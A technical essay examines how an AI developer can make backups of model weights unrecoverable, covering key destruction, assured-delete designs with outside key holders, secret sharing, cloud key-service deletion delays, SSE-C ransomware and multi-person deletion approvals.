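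If data reaches locked storage before encryption is switched on, the developer can upload an encrypted duplicate, but the readable original can't be deleted until its retention date. Readable data can also remain on a training machine. If the machine saves a checkpoint to its own flash drive before encrypting it, fragments may stay in the drive's spare cells after the file is deleted. The developer can avoid this by encrypting the checkpoint's shards in memory before saving them.

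### Keys that the provider holds

With a cloud provider's default encryption, the customer often has no key to destroy, and Google won't destroy a key while that key protects locked files. A customer who can order the provider to destroy a key still has to trust that the provider has kept no copy.

Encrypting the shards before upload avoids these problems, because the provider receives only ciphertext and never has the key. Google's safeguard also can't block the key's destruction, because Google's key service has no record of a key that the developer keeps elsewhere. But this means the safeguard can't protect the key from an extortionist or a dishonest administrator who gains access to the security module.

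### When a thief has the ciphertext or the key

Whether destroying the key helps after a theft depends on what the thief took. In the table, "the key" means the data key or the wrapping key.

| What the thief already has | Effect of destroying the developer's key | Effect of deleting the developer's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Prevents a later theft of readable weights from the backups | Prevents a later theft from the backups |
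| Ciphertext only | Makes the stolen copy useless | None, because the thief has a copy |
| Key only | None | Prevents the thief from getting the ciphertext |
| Ciphertext and key | None | None |

If the thief has only the ciphertext, destroying the key is better than deletion because it makes the data unreadable even in a copy the developer can't reach. A developer that finds a tape missing can destroy the key the same day, provided it first uses a new key to re-encrypt any data it wants to keep.

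A retention lock makes the theft of a key more dangerous because the developer can't delete the ciphertext until the lock expires. Until then, the developer can only try to stop the thief from reading it. If the developer destroys its own copy of the key, the thief becomes the only person who could read the backup. The developer should therefore block access to the ciphertext before destroying the key, and check the security module's logs for any data keys the module unwrapped for the intruder.

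An intruder with permission to use the module may also have used it to decrypt the checkpoint without seeing the wrapping key. The intruder then has readable weights, and destroying the key does not affect that copy.

### Whether someone could decrypt the data years later

Locked ciphertext may be around for years, and a stolen copy may last indefinitely. Boneh and Lipton raised this problem in 1996 and suggested longer keys than usual, such as a 224-bit key made by applying the triple DES cipher twice. The standard DES cipher of the time used a 56-bit key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found one in 56 hours.

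Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit key is far harder to find by search than a 56-bit key. An ordinary computer has to try half of the keys on average. A quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations faster, could use Grover's algorithm to search *N* keys in about (π/4)√*N* steps. For a 256-bit key, that is roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, each including a full run of the cipher. The steps must run in sequence, so sharing the search among *M* machines makes it only √*M* times faster.

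The table assumes a billion ordinary machines that each test a trillion keys a second, or a million quantum machines that each take a billion search steps a second. Both are deliberate overestimates of available computing power.

| Key length | Ordinary machines | Quantum machines |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | About 5 billion years | About 5 or 6 months |
| 256 bits | About 2 × 10⁴⁸ years | About 8 × 10¹⁸ years |

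A 256-bit key is therefore safe from a quantum search in practice. A 128-bit key, the minimum strength in NIST's final guidance, is probably safe too, but a developer has no good reason to accept the smaller margin for weights that must stay unreadable.

Quantum computers are a much bigger threat to public-key encryption, including RSA, because a different quantum method, Shor's algorithm, can calculate an RSA private key from the public one. Some backup systems wrap (encrypt) data keys with a public key so that the machine making the backup can't decrypt old backups. If a thief copies the ciphertext and the wrapped data key, a future quantum computer could recover the private key even though the developer has destroyed every copy of it. The thief could then unwrap the data key and decrypt the backup, even if it was encrypted with AES-256. The developer should wrap data keys with a 256-bit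 symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, or with a public-key method designed to resist quantum computers.

Someone could also find a flaw in the cipher that makes a full search unnecessary. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together EU data protection authorities, warns in its guidelines on blockchains that every encryption system has a limited lifespan, though nobody knows how long. Blockchains are shared records designed to be permanent, so the data on them will probably outlast the encryption. A checkpoint under a 90-day lock is a much easier case because the developer can delete the ciphertext once the lock expires. After that, the long-term risk comes only from copies outside the developer's control. By the time anyone breaks the cipher, newer models may also have made the old weights less valuable to a thief.

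Errors in using the cipher are a more immediate danger. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that the protection is only as strong as the weaker of the key and the encryption method. If software derives a 256-bit key directly from a random eight-character password, there are only about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ possible keys, and one machine testing a trillion a second would try them all in under two hours.

### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

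Chandramouli and Hibbard regard data as sanitized when nobody can feasibly read it, even if the ciphertext is still there. Data protection authorities have been more cautious on a similar question about personal data, which people in the EU can often require an organization to erase under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

In the blockchain guidelines, the EDPB accepts that deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, unless the key has already leaked or someone later breaks the encryption. But it says that "encrypted personal data is still personal data" and advises against putting such data on a blockchain at all. An organization that does so anyway must be able to make the data effectively anonymous when someone asks for erasure, and can't excuse a failure by saying deletion is technically impossible. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) turned down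 requests to recognize specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

Others read the EDPB's position more favourably. A commentary on the 2025 draft of the blockchain guidelines, published on the legal website Mondaq, lists destroying encryption keys among the EDPB's recommended ways of making data unidentifiable. A separate EDPB draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also supports this view. Under that draft, data can be anonymous if the chance of anyone identifying a person from it is insignificant in practice, given the means they are reasonably likely to use. If every copy of a strong key is gone, nobody has a realistic way to read the data, so the ciphertext arguably qualifies. But the EDPB says the draft doesn't interpret laws that require erasure. The law firm Slaughter and May criticizes the final blockchain guidelines for not explaining when encryption might amount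 to anonymization.

The disagreement is largely about whether erasure means that the data no longer exists or that nobody can recover the information. Ciphertext in a locked bucket still exists, so it doesn't meet the first definition however good the encryption is. Destroying the key meets the second as long as the cipher remains unbroken and nobody finds a copy of the key. The second definition is the one that matters for preventing the misuse of a model. The EDPB's warnings about leaked keys and broken ciphers apply to weights as much as to personal data.

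Authorities have been more flexible about backups. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities examined how organizations handle erasure requests, and 764 organizations answered their questionnaire. The report accepts that altering a backup may be unwise, because the organization may need it intact after a ransomware attack. The organization should then keep a list of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. Half of the authorities that responded were concerned about how organizations delete data from backups, and many organizations had no specific procedure for doing so. The EDPB may issue further guidance on how the GDPR's requirement to erase data "without undue delay" applies to backups. The report's discussion of backups doesn't settle whether destroying a key is enough.

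Danish practice is similar. According to the law firm NJORD Law, an organization should delete individual records from a backup if it can do so without risking damage to the rest. Otherwise it can leave the backup unchanged, note which records it has to delete, and remove them if it restores the backup. The firm says Denmark's data protection authority has confirmed this approach. The authority asks in its questionnaire for inspection visits, *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg hos XXX*, how an organization makes sure that deleted data doesn't return from an old backup.

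Keeping a list of deletions works for personal data because the main risk is that the organization will restore and use a deleted record by mistake. It would not work for dangerous weights, because a thief who restores the backup will ignore the list. Destroying the key gives much stronger protection than these authorities require for backups, but it may not satisfy a court order to delete a model. A developer under such an order should ask whether destroying the key is enough, and offer a date by which it will also delete the ciphertext.

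## Backing up keys that must one day be destroyed

In October 1996 Tim May, a member of the Cypherpunks mailing list on cryptography and privacy, objected that destroying keys only moves the problem. He had suggested that internet providers should really delete their customers' old messages, even from backups, and another member, Bill Frantz, had pointed to Boneh and Lipton's method. May answered that "keys = data", so the provider now has different data to delete. He expected many providers to back up the disk that held the keys.

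If a developer keeps an encrypted checkpoint in locked storage but has no backup of the key, a ransomware group can make all 14 TB of the checkpoint unreadable by deleting the 32-byte key. Storing the key in an immutable backup prevents this, but then nobody can destroy the key before its retention date, and the checkpoint stays readable until then.

In *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, Frantz (1996) accepted the point but still thought it valuable to reduce the amount of data that someone has to lose. The checkpoint is about 440 billion times the size of its key. May was right that the problem remains, but several protections that are impractical for weights are practical for keys. A hardware security module can hold the key and never release it, an operator can write it on paper, and software can replace it every night. A developer can also split it among five holders. With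 the usual method, each share is as large as the secret, so the five shares take up 160 bytes for the key but would take up 70 TB for the checkpoint.

Adam (1996), replying in the same thread, suggested that the provider encrypt each customer's backups with the customer's own public key. The provider would then have no private key to leave unsecured or hand over under a subpoena. A developer can use the same method to keep its keys from a cloud provider, but the developer must then solve May's problem itself.

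### A new master key at every backup

Boneh and Lipton had already proposed an answer. Their system keeps all the file keys in one key file. At each backup, it does the following:

1. It generates a new random master key.
2. It encrypts the key file with the master key and writes the result to tape.
3. It stores the master key somewhere other than the tape, and the previous master key is destroyed.

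Suppose a developer deletes a checkpoint's key on Monday afternoon. Sunday night's tape still has that key in a copy of the key file, encrypted under Sunday's master key. On Monday night a new master key replaces Sunday's, and nobody can open the old key file again. With daily backups, a deletion therefore becomes final within 24 hours, or sooner if the developer runs an extra backup. The old key files could even be in compliance mode, because they are unreadable without their master keys.

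This arrangement also protects against loss. If an intruder deletes the live key file, the developer can restore it from the latest backup with the current master key. If the master key is lost, the developer can make a new one and back up the live key file again. An intruder has to destroy both the live key file and the master key to make the checkpoints unreadable, so the developer should keep the two in separate places.

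Boneh and Lipton suggested two ways to store the master key. An operator could write it on paper or a floppy disk and destroy the previous copy. Alternatively, an outside server could generate a new public and private key pair every day and erase all but the newest private key. Every site in the world could use the same daily public key to encrypt its master key, then store the result on its own tape. After a disk crash, the site would send the encrypted master key to the server, which would check the sender's identity and decrypt the key.

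Some sites might want the server to keep its last three private keys, in case the newest tape is unreadable. With daily backups, a deletion would then take up to three days to become final. This extra protection against loss delays destruction, as a longer retention lock does.

### Outside key holders that keep no backups

Radia Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete* (2007), found two faults in this scheme. A server that has decrypted a site's master key can also read that backup of the key file. And a site that is down for longer than the server keeps its private keys loses all its data. If the server keeps three days of keys and a ransomware attack shuts the developer down for a week, the developer can no longer read the backups it needs to recover.

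Perlman, then at Sun Microsystems, designed a file system that relies on several outside key holders, called ephemerizers. Each holder generates key pairs, publishes the public keys, decrypts with the private keys on request and erases the private keys on schedule. The holders deliberately make no backups of their private keys, so there is only one copy of each key to erase. If one holder loses its keys, the file system uses the others.

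In a later talk, *Reliable Expiration of Data from a Storage System*, Perlman (2015) asked whether the design had simply pushed the problem onto the key holders, which is essentially May's objection. Perlman answered that a customer can get as much reliability as it wants by using enough "flaky" holders, provided that they fail independently. The holders should belong to different organizations, preferably in different countries, and have their own administrators and clocks.

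The holders can't read the data by themselves. To restore a backup, someone needs the encrypted files, a secret held by the file system's administrators, and help from enough of the key holders. A technique called blind decryption lets a holder decrypt a key without learning what the key is. Blind decryption can use RSA, in which the holder publishes the numbers *e* and *N* and keeps *d* secret. Raising a number to the power *e* encrypts it, and raising the result to the power *d* decrypts it, with all arithmetic done modulo *N*.

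1. The backup contains *M*ᵉ, the encrypted form of a key *M*.
2. The file system picks a random number *R* and sends the holder *M*ᵉ*R*ᵉ.
3. The holder raises this to the power *d* and returns *MR*.
4. The file system divides by *R* to get *M*.

The holder sees only *M* multiplied by a random number, so it learns nothing about *M*. A dishonest holder can therefore do harm only by erasing its private key too early or failing to erase it. A developer using this design today would need to replace RSA with a quantum-resistant method, for the reasons given earlier. Otherwise, only the administrators' secret would protect an old copy of the encrypted keys.

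Perlman describes three ways to use the holders, which differ in what makes a file unreadable.

### Files that expire on a fixed date

In the simplest scheme, each file gets an expiry date at creation. The file system has one master key for each date and uses it for every file that expires that day. It encrypts each master key with the holders' public keys for the same date, then backs up the result. When the date arrives, the holders erase their private keys for that date, and every backup of those files becomes unreadable, without any action by the owner.

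A holder needs only about 10,000 keys to cover dates up to 30 years ahead, and all its customers can share them. The file system contacts the holders only after a restart or a disaster. Perlman reduces that to one request by calculating each day's master key from the previous day's, as in the key chains described earlier.

An owner can extend a file's life by encrypting it again under a later date's key. If each file has its own data key, only that small key needs encrypting again. But an owner can't make a file expire sooner, because other customers still depend on the same holders' keys. A developer could therefore use this scheme to clear out routine checkpoints, but not to destroy a dangerous one early.

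A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a set date, while an expiry date on the encryption key guarantees that nobody can read the copy after a certain date. If a developer locks a checkpoint for 30 days and its key expires on day 31, a forgotten copy on a tape or in a second bucket becomes unreadable a day after the lock ends.

Both depend on clocks. A holder will erase its keys too early if its clock is fast, or too late if it is slow. To destroy the data by changing the time, an attacker would have to change the clocks at several organizations, which is much harder than changing the clock on one storage device.

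### Why Perlman advises against deletion on demand

The second scheme lets an owner delete any single file at any time. Each file has its own key in a table. Whenever the table changes, the file system encrypts the new version under a fresh random key, which is in turn encrypted with the holders' current public keys. Each holder keeps only two private keys for the file system, the current one and the previous one, and erases the older one on the file system's request. A deleted file becomes unrecoverable once the holders have erased the private key that protects the last version of the table that contained the file's key.

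Perlman shows how to build this scheme but argues against using it, and in the 2015 talk called on-demand deletion "a really bad idea". Suppose the holders replace their keys every week, and an intruder has spent a month quietly corrupting the table's keys for important files that nobody has opened recently. By the time anyone notices, every version of the table that the holders can still help to decrypt is corrupted. Those files are intact, but nobody can ever read them.

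The time between replacements is therefore both the time the owner has to notice an attack and the time a deletion takes to become final. A developer that replaces the keys every day can destroy a checkpoint within about a day, but has only about a day to discover tampering with the table. If it replaces them every 30 days, both periods are about 30 days. A retention lock creates the same conflict for the stored weights as this schedule does for the key table. Boneh and Lipton's daily master key has the same weakness.

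The danger may be smaller for a developer than for the file system Perlman had in mind, which might contain a million files. A developer with 90 checkpoints could test every key in the new table by decrypting a small piece of each checkpoint before letting the holders erase the old private key. The developer would have to run the test on a machine that an intruder in the file system couldn't reach. No source describes a developer doing this.

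Perlman found the same weakness in commercial key managers. Companies often bought several of these machines and synchronized them, so deleting a key on one also deleted it from the others. A single compromised or faulty machine could destroy a key everywhere. If the company also kept a separate backup of the key database, it could restore a key deleted this way, but it could no longer be sure that any deletion was final.

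### One key for a class of files

The third scheme suits model weights best. The owner groups files into a class and creates one class key for all of them. Each holder generates a key pair for that class alone, and the file system stores the class key encrypted so that no one can decrypt it without the holders' help. The owner can later have the holders erase their private keys, which makes the whole class unreadable. Perlman's example is a law firm that has to remove all its records about a former client.

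For a developer, a class could be one training run, or one week of a run. The encrypted class key never changes, so the developer can copy it widely and even store it in compliance mode next to the checkpoints. Only the holders' private keys, which have no backups, have to be destroyed. This avoids both of May's bad options, because ransomware can't delete the encrypted class key and the developer can comply with a destruction order without deleting it.

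An intruder who takes over the file system later can't corrupt the class key, because a good copy is already in storage. The intruder would have to persuade the holders to erase their private keys. Perlman calls this erasure conscious and auditable, and expects each organization to guard it with human checks, such as requiring several administrators to agree.

A class key can also help a company meet a legal duty to preserve evidence. Suppose a company that uses expiry dates is sued and may not delete anything. In Perlman's solution, the company asks each holder for one new key pair and makes an extra backup of all its unexpired master keys, encrypted with the new public keys. The files then remain recoverable after their expiry dates. When the case ends, the holders erase the new private keys. The original dates apply again, and any file past its date immediately becomes unreadable.

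### Locking a key instead of destroying it

A holder can also lock a key, which means refusing to use it without special authorization. Perlman's example is a spy ship that an enemy might capture. The crew wipes the keys from the ship's memory and the owner tells the holders to lock the class key, so the enemy gets the encrypted data but can't read it. To unlock the key, a senior official might have to visit the holder's site in person.

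Like revoking access, locking suits a developer that only suspects a theft. If an extortionist gets the key locked, the owner can prove its identity and recover the data, whereas an erased key would be permanently lost.

A locked key still exists, though, so an insider at the organization holding it or an impostor could recover it, or a court could order its release. A developer that has to guarantee destruction must eventually have the key erased.

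### How many shares to require

All these designs let the developer split a key into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to recover it. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. To require three shares out of five, the developer chooses a random parabola whose height at zero is the key and gives each holder a different point on it. Any three points determine the parabola, so three holders can calculate the key. Two points are consistent with every possible height at zero, so two holders together learn nothing about the key. This is exactly true because the software does the arithmetic modulo a large prime. For other values of *k*, the developer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

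A thief has to obtain *k* shares. Anyone who wants to destroy the key has to leave at most *k* − 1, and so must eliminate *n* − *k* + 1. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1:

*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1

When a key is split into five shares, the number needed to read it and the number that must be eliminated to destroy it add up to six. If reading the key requires one more share, a thief has to steal one more and the developer has to eliminate one fewer. Ransomware and accidents also become more dangerous, because the key is lost whether the developer, an extortionist or an accident eliminates that many shares. To make both theft and destruction harder, the developer needs more shares.

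Suppose, for illustration, that each share has a 5% chance of being lost before the developer needs it. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of surviving an order to destroy all five, perhaps because a holder made a copy, and that the shares fail independently. If three shares are needed, the key is lost when at least three of the five are lost. The probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

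or about 0.12%. The key survives a destruction order when at least three shares survive, which has the same probability.

| Shares needed to read the key | Shares to eliminate to destroy it | Chance of losing the key by accident | Chance that the key survives a destruction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (five full copies) | 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
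| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

A single copy of the key has a 5% chance of being lost by accident and a 5% chance of surviving a destruction order. Keeping five full copies almost eliminates accidental loss but raises the chance that a destruction order fails to more than one in five. Splitting the key into five shares, with three needed to recover it, makes both failures about 43 times less likely than with a single copy, so splitting reduces May's problem rather than just moving it.

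The result depends heavily on the holders failing independently. If there is a 1% chance that one event, such as a flaw in software that all five holders use, wipes out every share, the chance of losing the key rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If all five use the same model of security module and its erase command doesn't work, the key will survive even if every holder obeys the order to destroy it. This is why Perlman wants holders with as little in common as possible.

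A developer also has to replace lost shares. If one of the five is gone and three are still required, there is a 1.4% chance of losing at least two of the remaining four, which would destroy the key. Perlman's design lets the owner add new holders at any time, as long as enough of the old ones still work.

A split key can also be destroyed sooner than one stored as full copies. If the five holders erase their shares 1, 2, 4, 12 and 48 hours after the order, the key is gone after four hours, when the third share is erased. With five full copies, it would last 48 hours. The developer should still make sure that the slowest two comply, in case one of the others secretly kept its share.

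Shares no longer protect a key once someone has combined them. If the complete key remains on a machine after a restore, like the leftover data keys described earlier, destroying the shares is pointless.

### Waiting periods in cloud key services

Many cloud customers store their wrapping keys in the provider's key service instead of finding independent holders. The three largest providers all wait before deleting a key so that the customer can cancel a deletion requested by mistake or by an attacker.

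| Service | Shortest delay | Default | Longest delay | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service (KMS) | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | Whoever requests the deletion |
| Google Cloud KMS | 24 hours, or none for import-only keys | 30 days | 120 days | Whoever creates the key |
| Azure Key Vault, with purge protection | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days | Whoever creates the vault |

The key stops working as soon as someone requests its deletion, but it isn't destroyed until the delay ends. A developer that sees a theft in progress can therefore quickly stop the thief from unwrapping any more data keys, though data keys that machines have already unwrapped keep working. The thief may be able to cancel the deletion with a stolen administrator login, so the developer also has to revoke the thief's access.

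On AWS, an intruder who wants to destroy a key can choose the shortest delay, seven days, unless the owner's access policy forbids it. AWS logs the request, and the owner can set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key while it is awaiting deletion. An owner who notices within those seven days can still save the key. On Google Cloud, the intruder can't shorten the delay because nobody can change it after the key is created, according to *Key version states*.

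Deleting an AWS key takes longer if the customer has copied it to other regions, because the waiting period for the original starts only after AWS has deleted the last copy. Deletion then takes at least 14 days. AWS also keeps no list of the data that a key has encrypted, so a developer needs its own record of which checkpoints depend on which key.

By default, the owner of a key in Azure Key Vault can recover it for 90 days after it is deleted, as in the Storm-0501 attack. But anyone with the "purge" permission can remove a deleted key at once, unless the owner has turned on an optional setting called purge protection. Once this setting is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can purge a key early or turn the setting off, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. Microsoft also says that most Azure services that use these keys, including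 Azure Storage, require purge protection. A developer that encrypts weights in Azure Storage with a key from Key Vault therefore has to wait at least seven days to destroy the key.

### Copies that remain after the waiting period

May's bet about backups of the keys still holds for some of these services. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* says that Google periodically backs up all key material to guard against corruption. According to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*, a customer can't recover a key after the delay ends, but remnants can stay in Google's systems for up to 45 more days. The default delay is 30 days, so remnants can last up to 75 days after the customer asks for the key to be destroyed. Google Cloud previously allowed itself 180 days to remove them. Until the remnants are gone, a developer has to trust Google not to recover the key, whether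 by choice or under a government's orders.

AWS customers can also keep their keys in CloudHSM, a group of hardware security modules that AWS runs for a single customer. When the waiting period ends, AWS tries to delete the key from the modules, but not from their backups. Anyone who can restore one of those backups can recover the key. To destroy it, the customer has to find and delete every backup made since the key was created. A developer that misses one may believe it has destroyed a model that can still be decrypted.

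A developer can avoid the waiting period by importing its own key into AWS KMS. It generates the key, gives AWS a copy and keeps the original elsewhere, perhaps split among five holders. AWS's *Delete imported key material* explains that the developer can delete the imported copy at any time, which stops the key from working almost immediately. AWS describes this as a temporary measure, because the developer can import the key again. But if the developer also destroys the original, the deletion becomes permanent, assuming that AWS hasn't kept another copy.

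If an intruder deletes the imported copy of the key, the developer can restore it from the original. The developer can still destroy the key permanently by destroying both. However, AWS ties encrypted data to a particular entry in its key service as well as to the key material. If an intruder schedules the whole entry for deletion and nobody cancels it in time, importing the original into a new entry won't decrypt the data. The developer therefore still has to watch for deletion requests and cancel them within seven days.

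### Extortion with a key that only the attacker has

An attacker can also hold data to ransom by encrypting it with a new key. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) described such a campaign on Amazon S3 in January 2025. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found two victims and named the attacker Codefinger.

Codefinger used stolen or leaked AWS access keys, which work like passwords, with permission to read and write the victims' files. It generated its own encryption key and had S3 encrypt the files with it through a feature called SSE-C, in which the customer supplies the key with each request. S3 doesn't keep the key, and the logs record only a code calculated from it, which isn't enough to reconstruct the key. Codefinger then set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note.

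AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* confirms that attackers used valid logins to overwrite files in this way. AWS added automatic defences that stopped a high percentage of attempts, but it says it can't reliably tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. This is the same problem as the two identical requests, with encryption instead of deletion.

Mogull (2026), in *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector*, explains why SSE-C suited extortion better than AWS's own key service. Deleting a key from the key service takes at least seven days and attracts attention, so the victim has time to cancel the deletion. With SSE-C, the attacker needed no permissions for the key service, and AWS had no stored key to restore. A developer that wants to destroy weights quickly needs the same kind of key, one that nobody else has a copy of and that can be deleted without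 a waiting period. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends that customers encrypt data before upload if they must keep it from AWS.

Halcyon warned that the technique could become a systemic threat, but a year later Mogull wrote that it had not become common. AWS nevertheless announced in *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), published on April 6, that S3 would disable SSE-C for all new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted with it. If an account already contained an SSE-C file, AWS left the settings of all its existing buckets unchanged. The rollout finished that month, according to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, although new buckets in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are exceptions.

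The new default blocks an intruder who can only read and write files, as in the Codefinger attacks. An intruder who can also change a bucket's encryption settings can switch SSE-C back on. Other intruders can download the files, encrypt them on their own machines and upload them again. Transferring a 14 TB checkpoint takes about 31 hours in each direction over a one-gigabit connection, but much less from a rented machine inside the same cloud. None of these methods can remove an original version that is in compliance mode.

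## Deletion that needs several approvals or a waiting period

A developer can keep its backups deletable but make them hard for an intruder to delete. It can require several people to approve each deletion, or delay every deletion long enough for someone to notice a false request and cancel it. Storage companies sell both safeguards, and the designs below come from their general backup products, not from AI developers.

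### Dual authorization

US federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. One entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, requires two people to carry out any deletion of backups that the organization has designated. Both must know enough to judge whether the deletion follows the organization's policies.

A second entry, MP-6(7) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, applies the same two-person rule to wiping or destroying storage media. The second person also acts as a witness, which guards against mistakes and false claims that a device was wiped. A developer that shreds tapes needs such a witness because a dishonest employee could report a tape as destroyed and take it home.

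Both entries suggest rotating the duty among employees to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation is less useful against two people who are already working together, because it gives them more chances to be picked as a pair. If ten employees are eligible, two of them are colluding, and the company picks two permanent approvers at random, the chance that it picks both colluders is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. If it draws a new pair every month, the chance that the colluders serve together at least once in a year is 1 − (44/45)¹², or about 24%. Rotation works better against an outsider who wants to bribe the approvers, because the outsider has to find out who is on duty and bribe both of them before the next draw.

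### What an approval can unlock

Some products that require several approvals let the approvers authorize deleting a locked backup early, while others only let them authorize restoring one.

Microsoft's Azure Backup uses a gatekeeper called a Resource Guard, which Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes. A backup administrator runs the vault that holds the backups, and a security administrator owns the guard. A protected operation goes through these steps:

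1. The backup administrator asks the security administrator for permission.
2. The security administrator grants the backup administrator a temporary role on the guard.
3. The backup administrator starts the operation, and Azure checks for the role before carrying it out.
4. The security administrator withdraws the role, or it expires automatically.

The guard always covers turning off soft delete (the recovery period for deleted backups) and removing the guard itself. It can also cover deleting backups, shortening their retention and switching off immutability. But Microsoft says the vault's immutability setting is irreversible once the owner locks it, so the security administrator's approval can't remove it. If the owner has made soft delete permanent, a deleted backup stays recoverable for up to 180 days, even if both administrators agreed to delete it.

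The guard protects only the backups in the vault, so deleting the original checkpoints from the training system's storage needs no approval from the guard's owner. Restoring a backup doesn't need approval by default either, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*. That default suits office files, but a thief could restore a checkpoint to another machine and copy the weights. A developer should also require approval for restores.

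AWS's product has a similar name but nearly the opposite purpose. *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a team of approvers who can open a vault to a separate recovery account. The product is for customers who have lost control of their root login to an intruder. Their backups are still locked and safe, but they can't reach them without help from AWS's support staff. With an approval team, the recovery account sends a request, and if enough members agree, AWS creates an access point for restoring the backups. The team must also approve any request to detach it from the vault. AWS doesn't describe any way for the team to vote to delete a backup before its retention date, so the team could not help a developer destroy a model.

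Pure Storage, which makes storage hardware, lets approvers go further and change the settings of SafeMode, its protection for snapshots. Its *What is Enhanced SafeMode Management in Pure1?* says that no single person can erase a SafeMode snapshot before a preset time. The delay on its FlashArray machines can be 1 to 30 days, according to Ansible's *purestorage.flasharray.purefa_eradication module*. In the original process for changing the settings, at least two authorized people from the customer had to join a call with Pure's support staff. A customer could name up to five such people, and Pure Storage gave each a six-digit PIN. In the newer process, two administrators approve the change online and confirm their identity with a mobile phone.

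NetApp, another storage maker, has a feature called privileged delete that removes a file before its retention date. NetApp offers it only in Enterprise mode, the weaker form of its SnapLock retention lock, and requires the customer to create an audit log first. The owner can disable the feature permanently. It works on one file at a time, as NetApp's *Can Volumes be deleted with SnapLock privileged-delete parameter?* explains, so a developer with weights split across several thousand files would need a script.

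| System | Who has to agree | Whether they can delete a locked backup early |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Resource Guard | The backup administrator and the guard's owner | Only if the immutability setting is unlocked, and soft delete may still keep the data for months |
| AWS multi-party approval | A set number of team members | No |
| Pure Storage SafeMode | Two authorized people, plus Pure's support staff in the original process | Yes, after changing the SafeMode settings |
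| NetApp privileged delete | One SnapLock administrator | Yes, in Enterprise mode only |

Privileged delete needs only one person, but NetApp also sells multi-admin verification, which requires another administrator to approve selected commands before they run. In version 9.19.1 of NetApp's software, the commands protected by default include those that change the system's date and those that add or remove time servers. This makes it harder for an intruder to end a lock early by setting the clock forward.

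### Stolen logins and absent approvers

Raising the number of shares needed to read a split key makes the key easier to destroy. Requiring more approvals for deletion doesn't have this advantage. It makes deletion harder for both the security chief and an extortionist, because they need the same approvals.

Suppose a developer has five approvers. For each one, there is a 10% chance that an intruder has taken over the login and a 70% chance that the approver would answer an emergency request within an hour, and all these events are independent.

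| Approvals needed | Chance that the intruder has enough logins | Chance that a genuine request succeeds within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

On these figures, requiring three approvals instead of one makes the attack about 48 times less likely to succeed, but roughly one in six genuine emergency requests would not be approved within the first hour. The developer can make such delays less common by paying approvers to be on call, as hospitals do with surgeons.

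The 0.86% chance of a successful attack with three approvals assumes that the logins are independent, but most companies manage all their logins in one identity system. If there is a 2% chance that an intruder controls that system, the chance of a successful attack rises to about 2.8%. Even requiring all five approvals would not bring it below 2%.

An intruder doesn't need every approver's password if an administrator account can create new approvers. Storm-0501 took over an account with the highest role in the victim's Azure directory. If a Resource Guard had been in the same directory, the group could presumably have given itself the role needed to approve its own deletions. Microsoft therefore rates a guard in a separate directory, or tenant, as the most secure arrangement, and says that an intruder with stolen logins from the main tenant then can't carry out protected operations unless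 a security administrator in the second tenant approves. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) similarly advises separating backup systems from the company's main Windows directory.

AWS recommends managing the approval team in a second organization with its own logins. Since May 2026, AWS (2026) has required each approver to enter a six-digit code sent by email. The code stops a thief who has only an approver's password. It helps much less against an intruder who can read the company's email, or who controls the identity system where AWS looks up the email address.

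Insiders can defeat any of these systems if enough of them agree. In a small company, one may be enough, because Microsoft allows the same person to be both backup and security administrator if they use separate accounts. Separate accounts protect against the theft of one login but not against a dishonest employee who holds both.

Insiders can also collude to block a deletion. When three of five approvers must agree, any three can block it by refusing or not answering. When there are only two approvers and both must agree, either can block it alone. A developer that expects some employees to object to destroying a model has to consider this before choosing the approvers.

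Coercion is harder to address. A criminal who threatens two approvers gets two genuine approvals, and no login check will detect the threat. Pure Storage's original process gave support staff a chance to notice something odd on the phone, but the newer online process removes it. A waiting period helps more, because an approver who gives in to a threat can still raise the alarm before the deletion happens.

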